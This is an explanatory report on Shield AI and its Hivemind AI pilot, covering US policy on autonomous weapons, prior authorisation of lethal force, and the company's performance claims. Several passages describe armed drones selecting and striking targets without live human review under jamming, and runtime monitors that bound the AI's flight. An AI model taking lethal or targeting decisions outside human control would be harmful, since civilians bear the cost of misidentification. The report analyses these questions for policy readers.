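# Shield AI's founders on AI pilots, human control of lethal force and rapid fielding

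## Shield AI, its founders and the rules on autonomous weapons

Shield AI is an American defence company that makes drones and the software that flies them. Brandon Tseng, an engineer and former Navy SEAL, started it in 2015 with his brother Ryan, who had already built and sold a technology company, and Andrew Reiter, a specialist in AI and autonomy. They designed their software, Hivemind, to keep an aircraft on its mission after an enemy has jammed satellite navigation and cut the radio link to the people on the ground. Brandon Tseng also says that a human will always make the decision to kill. In a sense that is possible for a weapon with no radio link, but only if the human decides before the aircraft loses contact, and much then depends on how precisely that person has to describe the target. US policy on this point is looser than many people, including some military officers, think.

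### The company

The first problem Brandon Tseng wanted to solve was close-quarters combat. SEALs clear a building room by room, and someone has to go through each door first without knowing who is behind it. In Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), an interview in the consulting firm's magazine, he recalled the idea of putting self-driving technology on a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, to help with those missions. A drone loses GPS and its radio signal inside a building, so this one would have to navigate on its own. A Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18s told him that jamming over Syria had begun to cut off GPS and radio for large military drones too. The drone was therefore designed to work without a radio link from the start, when its only job was to look around a room.

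Ryan Tseng had founded WiPower, a wireless-charging company, sold it to the chipmaker Qualcomm and run Qualcomm's charging business for about four years. In CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of a talk at a Washington think tank, he recalled thinking that his brother's plan was an amazing mission but a dumb business. Investors also thought it was a dumb business. The first offer, of $5 million, required the company to drop defence work. The founders turned it down, with Reiter saying he would rather go out of business, and in 2016 they took $800,000 that let them keep their plan. Their first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with start-ups.

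Shield AI later expanded from quadcopters to larger aircraft by buying two companies, Martin UAV and Heron Systems. Martin UAV made the V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically. Heron Systems had won a Pentagon contest in which its software beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. Ryan Tseng dates both deals to 2020. His brother puts them in 2021, alongside a $225 million funding round. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, also gives 2021 for the V-BAT deal, so 2021 is very probably right.

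In May 2025 Gary Steele, who had run the software companies Proofpoint and Splunk, replaced Ryan Tseng as chief executive. Ryan became chief strategy officer and oversees corporate development and acquisitions. Brandon is president and handles growth, customers and investors from Washington. Both brothers still own significant stakes, though the company told Mathews that leadership decisions belong to the board as a whole. Brandon Tseng therefore makes his promises about lethal force as a founder and the president of a company that Steele runs.

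Shield AI was valued at $5.6 billion as of December 2025. Its 2025 revenue was about $300 million, $100 million short of target. The company blames the shortfall on a 2024 accident, after which customers delayed orders. A V-BAT had tipped over during a Navy test, and its propeller cut off the tips of three of a servicemember's fingers. Steele suspected that more than half of the 2025 business came from outside the United States.

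Shield AI calls Hivemind an AI pilot, meaning software that flies an aircraft and carries out its mission without a remote pilot. The company also sells Hivemind to other manufacturers as a set of development tools. The V-BAT can fly for about 13 hours and mainly finds and tracks targets for others to hit. The X-BAT, which the company unveiled in October 2025, is a planned uncrewed, jet-powered combat aircraft that doesn't need a runway.

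### When the human decides

Suppose an air force sends an armed drone to a ten-mile stretch of coast road where it expects to find enemy missile launchers.

With a human in the loop, the drone finds a launcher, sends back a picture and holds its fire. An officer checks the picture for a bus or a house nearby, then approves or refuses the shot. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can approve the shot, so the drone cannot attack.

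With a human on the loop, the drone finds the launcher and attacks by itself while the officer watches and has, say, twenty seconds to call it off. Jamming does more harm here than when every shot needs approval, because losing contact lets the attack go on instead of preventing it. Engineers can make the drone break off whenever it loses contact, but then it is useless under jamming, which is the condition Shield AI builds for.

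Prior authorisation moves the decision to before take-off. For example, a commander permits attacks on launchers of a certain model, on a particular stretch of road, between two and four in the morning. The drone flies out, loses contact, finds something that matches and fires. A human decided in the sense that someone accountable chose the kind of target, the place and the hours, but nobody looked at this particular launcher or knew that a bus was next to it. The main question is whether that counts as a human deciding to kill. Two people can both say "a human always decides" without noticing that they disagree about this.

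An older and less contentious way to attack without a communications link is for the commander to choose a specific target, such as a launcher that a satellite photographed an hour ago, and send a missile at it. Nobody needs to communicate with the missile in flight because the commander has already chosen the target. This differs from prior authorisation, in which the commander approves a description of what may be attacked. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction.

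### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets and even time the shot, but it is for use only against individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

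A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a commander who names one photographed launcher has therefore sent a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander who gives advance permission to attack any launcher of that model along the road has sent an autonomous one, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

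Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and thinks doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgment. But the directive does require a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended. A drone with no radio link cannot get more input, so it would have to stop.

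The policy determines which systems need extra scrutiny, but it neither prohibits nor permits any specific type, as a commentary in Lawfare explains. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase. According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles has no time to seek approvals, while commanders planning a strike on a town do. But a standard that changes with the setting is also hard to fail, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed its chance to clear up the ambiguity when it reissued the directive. The Pentagon kept the wording, which CNAS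 (2023), another Washington think tank, called a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

People often assume the Pentagon's directive requires a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defence against drones at the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". A company that promises a human in the loop for every strike therefore goes beyond the Pentagon's requirements, while one that promises human judgment in the directive's sense is only promising to build what its customer's rules already require.

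The directive does add a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that operators can exercise that appropriate judgment, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commanders intend, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also require plans for realistic testing before development and the results before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment requires a new review, which could complicate Shield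 AI's hopes of moving its software from one aircraft to another.

Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

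The two defensive exemptions cover firing at equipment but not at people. The drone that hunts launchers along the coast road fits none of the four exemptions. Letting operators switch the approval requirement on and off would not help, because a weapon with both modes also needs the review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and outsiders can't easily find out how often the Pentagon has used or waived it. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. By 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). If that is still the practice, outsiders cannot check whether an armed aircraft running Hivemind has passed the review, avoided it or never needed it. Programme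 offices may not follow the policy closely either. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that a weapon fits the department's principles for responsible AI, but *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog which found that Pentagon projects, including weapons, do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely.

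The directive also covers only part of Shield AI's business. It binds the Pentagon but not its suppliers, and it excludes unarmed aircraft, so a V-BAT that locates a missile battery for someone else's rockets to strike does not count as a weapon system. Exports need approval under separate rules, and Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control over such weapons once they leave the country. After the sale, a foreign customer is constrained by its own policy, the law of war and any conditions the company wrote into the contract.

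AI vendors that set conditions on the use of their models can face pressure from the US government. The Pentagon has moved to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

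### The 2026 rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was September 3. No announcement of a new version seems to have followed, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

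The memorandum supports arguments both for and against weapons that work out of contact. Its main aim is speed, and it orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The words "human judgment" do not appear in it. But it calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that for a drone while jamming has cut its link. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

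The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, would write both the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would also have to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. A strict reading of the supervision rule would exclude a drone that hunts launchers with its radio jammed, though under a looser reading, limits that a commander sets before take-off might be enough. The looser reading is probably closer to what the senators intended, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

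## How Hivemind flies an aircraft and how well it works

When a drone loses its radio link, it must do the remote pilot's job itself. American military tests confirm that Hivemind can fly a jet and manoeuvre it against simulated opponents. Much less is public about how well it recognises targets. Shield AI has given a hit rate for attacks in real wars but has not said how often those attacks hit the wrong target.

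### One mission, stage by stage

In The War Zone's 2024 interview *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, Tseng described two missions for the V-BAT, one of which is finding radars and missile batteries. He planned to start with teams of four. Such a team could search a coast road for missile launchers so that someone else's rockets can hit them. Tseng divides the work into perception, cognition and action, a scheme he credits to the company's chief technology officer, a former robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

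Perception starts with working out where the aircraft is. GPS signals are weak by the time they arrive from satellites, so they are easy to drown out. One substitute is a camera that photographs the ground and matches the picture to a stored map. Ryan Tseng told a CSIS audience that such a camera works in only one of about eight big conditions. He didn't list all eight, but he mentioned cloud, night and the ocean as problems. Day or night, clear or cloudy, and land or sea make eight combinations, and the camera suits only clear daylight over land.

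The other conditions call for other sensors. Thermal cameras help in the dark, and star cameras help on clear nights. Inertial sensors, which track every acceleration and turn, work in any weather, although their errors build up over time. Radio signals and the Earth's magnetic field provide more information. The software combines the available data into a best estimate.

If the aircraft misjudges its own position, every later step that relies on that position will be wrong too. In Ukraine in 2024, a V-BAT that lost GPS earlier than its engineers had planned for flew about 60 kilometres in the wrong direction. Smaller errors may be more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. A V-BAT works out a launcher's coordinates from its own, so if its position estimate is 200 metres off, rockets aimed at those coordinates will land roughly 200 metres from the launcher.

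The software also maps its surroundings and labels what the sensors pick up. Tseng's examples include a person, a door, a missile system and a friendly pilot. If a commander has permitted attacks on one model of launcher, the software has to label that model correctly without help. Tseng gave no error rate for the labelling.

Cognition is the choice of what to do next, for one aircraft or for a team. For instance, when one V-BAT spots a possible launcher, it might circle for a better look while the other three spread out to cover its stretch of road. An ordinary autopilot can't do this because it follows a route planned in advance. According to Tseng, aircraft in a Hivemind team react to each other, to enemy threats and to civilians on the ground. He compares different missions to the skills of a self-driving car, such as parking or joining a motorway. He says about 90% of the company's work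 carries over from one aircraft to the next, but software good at dogfights isn't necessarily good at finding launchers.

Action means turning the plan into movements of the aircraft. On larger aircraft, Hivemind leaves part of this to separate flight autonomy software, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Hivemind supplies the mission autonomy, which an Air Force officer calls "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

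All of this runs on computers inside the aircraft, which engineers call edge computing. A remotely piloted drone sends its pictures to the ground and waits for instructions, so jamming leaves it without a pilot. A V-BAT running Hivemind can keep searching when jammed, but it still needs a radio link to report that it has found the launcher.

### What the safety monitors limit

Engineers normally have to show in advance that each piece of flight software is safe, which is very hard with machine learning because nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Runtime assurance surrounds the AI with simpler software that engineers can check. Shield AI is building its version to *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the international standards body ASTM. Engineers first set bounds on what the aircraft may do. A safety monitor tracks the AI,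 the aircraft or both. If the AI is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and a recovery function takes over. The monitor can return control to the AI once its behaviour is acceptable again.

Shield AI's monitors sit between Hivemind and the flight control software. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), written by one of the company's engineering directors, describes how they protect against hitting the ground and other aircraft. The tests he reports all used small aircraft. In June 2025 the system sounded a "pull up" alert in a Cessna when it detected simulated terrain. In August Hivemind planned a route into a simulated terrain hazard while flying a remote-controlled aircraft, and the monitor intervened to prevent the crash. In a November test, a light aircraft caught between terrain and traffic on its right escaped by turning left and climbing. The company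 planned to offer the monitors to customers by mid-2026.

A similar idea has worked on a fast jet, though with different software and a human at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 that tested a safety filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomy. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits.

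These monitors check whether the aircraft is flying safely, not whether its target is lawful, so a drone can fly safely until it hits a school bus. On a one-way attack drone, the ground-collision protection has to stop working at the end of the flight, because the drone is meant to crash.

Engineers can also add a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. A geofence could keep a drone to the stretch of road that a commander named, and a clock could keep it to the permitted hours. Hivemind would still have to recognise whether a vehicle on that road is a launcher.

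Gerald Mako is more hopeful in *Compliance by Design I* (2026), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute. He argues that runtime bounds make the aircraft more predictable, which could help commanders judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The help is probably slight, because proportionality depends on who is near the target when the drone arrives, and predictable flying only helps a commander know where the drone might go. Mako accepts that serious problems remain, including people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily and the difficulty of fully validating proprietary algorithms under jamming.

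### Simulated dogfights and real jets

Much of Shield AI's work on fighter jets comes from Heron Systems, which won its simulated dogfights at the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, as DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Heron's software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. But C4ISRNET pointed out that the conditions weren't realistic, partly because the AI had perfect information. A real pilot has to find the opponent and keep track of it, which the contest didn't test.

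In December 2022 four teams, including Shield AI, flew different AI pilots on a real aircraft, the X-62A, over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The programme manager reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. Brandon Tseng calls the 2022 flights the first autonomous F-16 dogfights in the real world, although the opponents were simulated.

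In 2023, the X-62A fought a real opponent, a crewed F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. It could work this quickly partly because a separate "safety trip" system on the X-62A lets engineers fly a new version of the AI within hours, an official told the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

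These flights are good evidence that an AI can fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but weaker evidence about whether it wins. The Pentagon had not said who won when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) came out. Neither that article nor Kohler's identifies whose AI was flying, though both list Shield AI among several companies that supported the programme. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that Shield AI had set a goal of a live dogfight between a human and an AI in 2023 and had met it.

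Brandon Tseng made a much stronger claim in his interview with The War Zone: "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot". He called this superhuman. He didn't say who the opponents were, how many fights there had been, what counted as a win or whether the aircraft were real.

The 99.9% figure almost certainly comes mainly from simulation. It means about one loss in a thousand fights, but the X-62A made only 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Shield AI would have needed nearly 50 fights per flight to reach a thousand, and it shared the aircraft with other teams. A simulated record can still be useful, but it depends heavily on how good the opponents are and how much the AI can see. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said more cautiously in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the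 test".

The Navy's 2025 flights tested teamwork using the BQM-177A, a target drone that imitates an anti-ship cruise missile. On August 5, Shield AI flew two, one to test the software that turns mission commands into manoeuvres and the other to try some autonomous behaviours, according to Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025).

The test on December 11 was harder. Two BQM-177As defended patrol areas under the direction of a virtual F/A-18 while two simulated enemy aircraft tried to get in. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, reports in *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) that the drones responded according to their orders, but not whether they would have stopped the attackers. The company's announcement, carried by ASDNews, describes more advanced decision-making than in earlier tests but doesn't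 give a score either.

Hivemind then flew the YFQ-44A, Anduril's uncrewed jet for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which will send drones to fight alongside crewed fighters. On February 24, 2026, the jet took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and carried out a series of tests. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then took control and repeated them before the aircraft landed. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, confirmed the switch at the Air & Space Forces Association's Warfare Symposium. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind passed every test point, including mid-air updates to its mission and "initial operational behaviors".

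The flight showed that the Air Force can change the AI pilot without changing the aircraft. The Air Force has written a common standard that separates mission autonomy from flight autonomy, so that frequent updates to one don't endanger the other. But a new AI pilot for an autonomous weapon could need another review under Directive 3000.09, even if it flies as safely as the old one.

In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force production contract to put Hivemind on the new aircraft. Several of them flew in formation under Hivemind on October 26, according to a company statement that Comoglio (2026) reports in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. They also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) describes in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Fighting at that range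 is a different skill from dogfighting, so wins in close combat are little evidence of how well Hivemind does it.

In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, writes that it is "genuinely hard" to build mission autonomy that works in combat and not just in a simulator or on a test range. The evidence from jets still comes from simulators and tests. For evidence from combat, the company points to smaller, cheaper aircraft.

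### From finding targets to hitting them

Shield AI started with drones that looked for threats, but it now supplies software for weapons too. In spring 2025, Rogoway reported in *MQ-35 V-BAT's Capabilities Grow, Micro Guided Munitions Coming Next Year* that the V-BAT would get small guided munitions in 2026. An armed V-BAT would come under the Pentagon's directive.

Shield AI has also worked with Destinus, a Dutch weapons start-up, on the Hornet, a drone interceptor that stands in for Destinus's planned Ruta cruise missile. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes three rounds of trials. In the first, in Spain, Hivemind flew basic circuits, managed its own altitude and speed, and obeyed geofences.

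The second round took place in Oklahoma, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. A V-BAT flew with several Hornets, looking for targets and relaying radio messages. Hivemind timed the Hornets so they could approach targets chosen by an operator from several directions at once. When the V-BAT sent a new target location, a Hornet planned a new low-level route by itself and allowed for threats that appeared on the way. The third round, back in Spain, covered the whole sequence from mission planning to diving, on command, onto a target an operator had picked.

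The trials show that Hivemind can bring a weapon to a target and change course on the way. They are weaker evidence that it can strike under jamming. The second round depended on new radios and data links, the third also tested those links, and Shield AI doesn't describe a dive with the link cut. The company says operators kept human-on-the-loop authority throughout, but they could use it only while they had contact with the weapon.

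Yet Shield AI says in the same account that Hivemind is flying one-way attack drones in Ukraine "without GPS and communications". Nobody can supervise the drones' final dives, and the company doesn't say whether a person picks each target before launch or only gives prior authorisation.

In May 2026 the Pentagon picked Hivemind for its Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a cheap one-way attack drone that the military wants to launch in large numbers to overwhelm enemy defences. Hivemind is meant to coordinate groups of these drones, and Shield AI planned a demonstration for the autumn in which one operator would command a swarm. In its announcement, as carried by ASDNews, the company promises that humans will control strike decisions while the software handles navigation, coordination and "execution", but it doesn't explain where a strike decision ends and execution begins.

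At the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026, Ryan Tseng told Trimble (2026) that jamming had cut the combat hit rate of GPS-guided munitions to less than 5%. He said "the best autonomous weapons right now" hit more than 75% of the time (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). If both numbers are right, an army that needs 20 jammed weapons to hit one target might need only one or two autonomous ones.

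Some improvement is plausible, because a weapon that relies on GPS has little to steer by when it loses the signal, while one that can recognise the ground or its target can steer by that instead. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Trimble's article gives 75% as the rate for munitions with Hivemind, but Tseng's quoted words are about the best autonomous weapons, which can do much better than the average. Tseng doesn't name the weapons or say whether all of them use Hivemind.

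He also didn't say how many launches the 75% was based on, so it could mean three hits out of four or 3,000 out of 4,000. The rate also depends on which launches he counted. If 50 of 100 drones are shot down or get lost and 45 of the rest hit their targets, the hit rate is 90% of the drones that arrived but 45% of those launched. The type of target matters too, because a parked fuel truck is easier to hit than a launcher that moves every few minutes. The numbers come from the company that sells the software, and there is no sign that anyone outside it has checked them.

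The biggest gap in the data is what happened to the weapons that missed. A jammed GPS-guided bomb can land almost anywhere, so better guidance could spare many civilians. But an autonomous weapon can mistake a bus for a launcher and hit it accurately, which the older bomb cannot do. If the operator never learns what the drone struck, some of those mistakes could even be counted as hits. Tseng gave no figure for strikes on the wrong target.

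## What the founders and their colleagues say about the decision to kill

Brandon Tseng promises that a human will always make the decision to kill. Shield AI's general counsel and the head of its aircraft division have described weapons that select targets on their own within limits that a person sets. These positions are compatible only if giving permission in advance counts as making the decision. Tseng's latest remarks suggest that he thinks it does, although he hasn't said so explicitly.

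### Jim Carlson's case for smarter weapons

The company's top lawyer made the fullest argument in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* (Carlson, July 2023). He called it inevitable that militaries would arm autonomous systems, and said they already had. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s could search for Soviet ships and attack them, which arguably made it the first fully autonomous weapon in service. Carlson wrote that Shield AI wasn't focused on automating lethality and mainly wanted to help drones do reconnaissance under jamming. Hivemind now flies one-way attack drones in Ukraine, so that reassurance is out of date.

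Carlson used to fly attack helicopters for the Marines. His Hellfire missiles sometimes missed, so he chose launch paths that would keep a stray missile away from civilians. He argues that a smarter weapon gives the operator more ways to limit harm. For example, an operator could tell it to hit a spot only if it confirms that an enemy military vehicle is there, and otherwise to abort. He compares rejecting such software to taking the laser guidance off a Hellfire and making the pilot do all the aiming.

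Carlson's argument works well for software that cancels attacks, but much less well for software that starts them. In the abort example, a person has already picked the spot and the software can only call off the attack. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, the result is no worse than with an ordinary missile, which would have hit the spot anyway. Commanders might still order riskier strikes because they trust the software to abort. The Tomahawk, however, searched for its own targets, so it could have sunk a ship that nobody had chosen.

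### Brandon Tseng and Palmer Luckey

In late September 2024 Brandon Tseng gave TechCrunch the best-known version of his promise about the decision to kill. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he told MacColl (2024) in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*. He said this was also the US military's position. When MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position, Tseng called it "a crazy hypothetical" and added, "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that."

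Five days later Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, said at Pepperdine University that America's adversaries ask whether a robot should ever decide who lives and dies because the question makes a good sound bite (TechCrunch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*). He also asked what moral high ground there was in a landmine that can't recognise a school bus (AI News, *Silicon Valley Debates the Role of AI in Autonomous Weapons & Warfare*). He later told Fox News Sunday that life-and-death decisions are too morally fraught "to not apply the best technology available to you" (Thubron, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*).

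Luckey compares AI weapons with landmines, and he is right that a weapon able to recognise a bus is better. A weapon that a person aims is the fairer comparison, because that is what a commander hunting missile launchers would otherwise use. Whether AI is the best technology for the job depends on how often it picks the wrong target, and Shield AI hasn't published that figure for Hivemind.

The two founders' statements differ more than their companies' products do. Tan cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that operators of its Altius drone must approve each attack, even though the drone could carry out the whole mission alone. Soon afterward, a Shield AI executive described a fighter that attacks on permission given in advance.

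Tseng made a looser commitment in a written statement to the Senate. He quoted the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that all systems, "including lethal autonomous weapon systems", allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and wrote that Shield AI builds accordingly. The passage implies that the Pentagon may have such weapons, so a company could build them and still comply.

Ryan Tseng doesn't seem to have made a similar promise in public. At the Paris arms fair in June 2026, he praised the hit rate of "the best autonomous weapons". The phrase is odd because the company's president opposes fully autonomous weapons, but Ryan Tseng may only have been using the term loosely.

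### Armor Harris's search-and-attack case

When Shield AI unveiled the X-BAT in October 2025, TWZ interviewed the company's aircraft chief, Armor Harris, for *The Rise Of X-BAT*. The interviewer asked whether Shield AI was preparing for a time when the military no longer insists on a human in the loop. Harris replied that the company believes a human should be "on-the-loop for an offensive kill decision", which is a weaker condition than having a human in the loop.

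In one of several missions he then described, the X-BAT patrols a block of airspace near an aircraft carrier and shoots at anything that enters, after an electronic check for friendly aircraft. Harris thinks this is fairly uncontroversial and compares it to the automatic guns that already defend Navy ships. The comparison is fair for incoming missiles but less reassuring for aircraft with people in them, because the check asks for a coded reply, and an aircraft that doesn't answer could be an enemy or a friend with a broken radio.

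The offensive mission is harder to reconcile with Brandon Tseng's promise. Someone tells the X-BAT to look for "this target in this area", and it is authorised to attack if it can identify the target with "two phenomenologies", meaning two different kinds of sensing.

Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a ten-mile coast road. The X-BAT might pick up the launcher's radio emissions and then match its shape with a thermal camera. Requiring both makes mistakes less likely. For example, if each sensor mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher once in 100 times, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. At that rate, a force that inspects a million lorries would still misidentify 100 of them. A good decoy can also fool both sensors. And a second sensor doesn't help if the launcher is real but a bus is parked next to it, unless someone has also programmed the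 aircraft to look for buses.

Whether a human chose the target depends on what Harris means by "this target". If a commander picked out one particular launcher, a human chose it, and the Pentagon would class the X-BAT as semi-autonomous. If the commander named only a model of launcher, the X-BAT selects which vehicle to destroy, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs the Pentagon's senior review.

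While the link works, a supervisor can call off the attack. Harris doesn't say whether the X-BAT must break off when the link fails or may attack unsupervised. He says that without a network the X-BAT "can also hunt on its own", but he was talking about its sensors and may not have meant that it could fire.

Gerald Mako runs into the same confusion in a legal analysis for the Lieber Institute. Mako describes Hivemind as human-on-the-loop but also says that the AI proposes actions and doesn't independently authorise lethal force. A system that can only propose an attack has a human in the loop. Harris's offensive mission fits Mako's description only if the commander's advance permission counts as the authorisation.

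### What "allowed" means

In a 2026 Masters of Scale podcast interview, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Brandon Tseng repeated his promise that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision". He added that the system helps carry out the commander's intent, and that such systems won't make these decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so".

Read literally, that last condition means that the systems can make lethal decisions once humans have allowed them to. This would cover Harris's offensive mission, although Tseng didn't mention it and may not agree with Harris about it. He could also have meant only that the software won't act outside its instructions. He compared it to his self-driving Tesla, which will never decide to start flying. But a Tesla can't fly, whereas only its instructions will stop an armed X-BAT from attacking. A self-driving car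 also makes thousands of choices by itself after its owner picks a destination, which is close to how prior authorisation works.

The best argument against relying on advance permission comes from Tseng's own experience. He said in the same interview that for every Hellfire strike from a Predator drone, the military called off 25 others because civilians might be at risk or because nobody knew who was inside a building. The number is probably a rough recollection, but it suggests that much of the good that human decisions did in Afghanistan came from people looking at a particular place and calling off the strike. A commander who gives permission before take-off can't call off a strike because of a bus that arrives later, so the software would have to do it.

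Shield AI also can't always check whether its customers keep the promise. Tseng said that about two-thirds of the company's revenue in the previous year came from abroad, and that allies can choose not to share what happened on a mission.

### One person and a million drones

Tseng told MacColl in 2024 that "a single person could command and control a million drones", and that technology does not limit how much one person can command effectively. He compared this to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy directs whole fleets. The comparison is awkward because Ender believes his final battle is a training exercise, so the human in command gives all the orders without knowing what he is deciding.

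Suppose each drone proposes one target an hour and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each target, which is very little time to check for a bus. One reviewer could handle 360 drones, so a million drones would need about 2,800 reviewers working at any given moment. One person working without sleep could keep up with a million drones only if each drone proposed a target about once every 116 days.

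Tseng could reply that commanding drones isn't the same as approving strikes. One person might direct the whole force while thousands of others review targets, and most of the drones might be scouting or jamming. A single decision can also cover many drones, such as an order to destroy a particular column of 40 tanks. Any of these arrangements would fit his promise. But if one person controls a million drones that find and attack scattered targets, that person must be approving descriptions of targets and letting software choose the individual ones.

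Militaries have accepted something like this for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which Tan dates to the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives onto them. Commanders also routinely fire missiles that find their targets after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that human judgment over the use of force means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. On that reading, a commander who names the target type, the road and the hours has exercised judgment, so Tseng's promise still holds.

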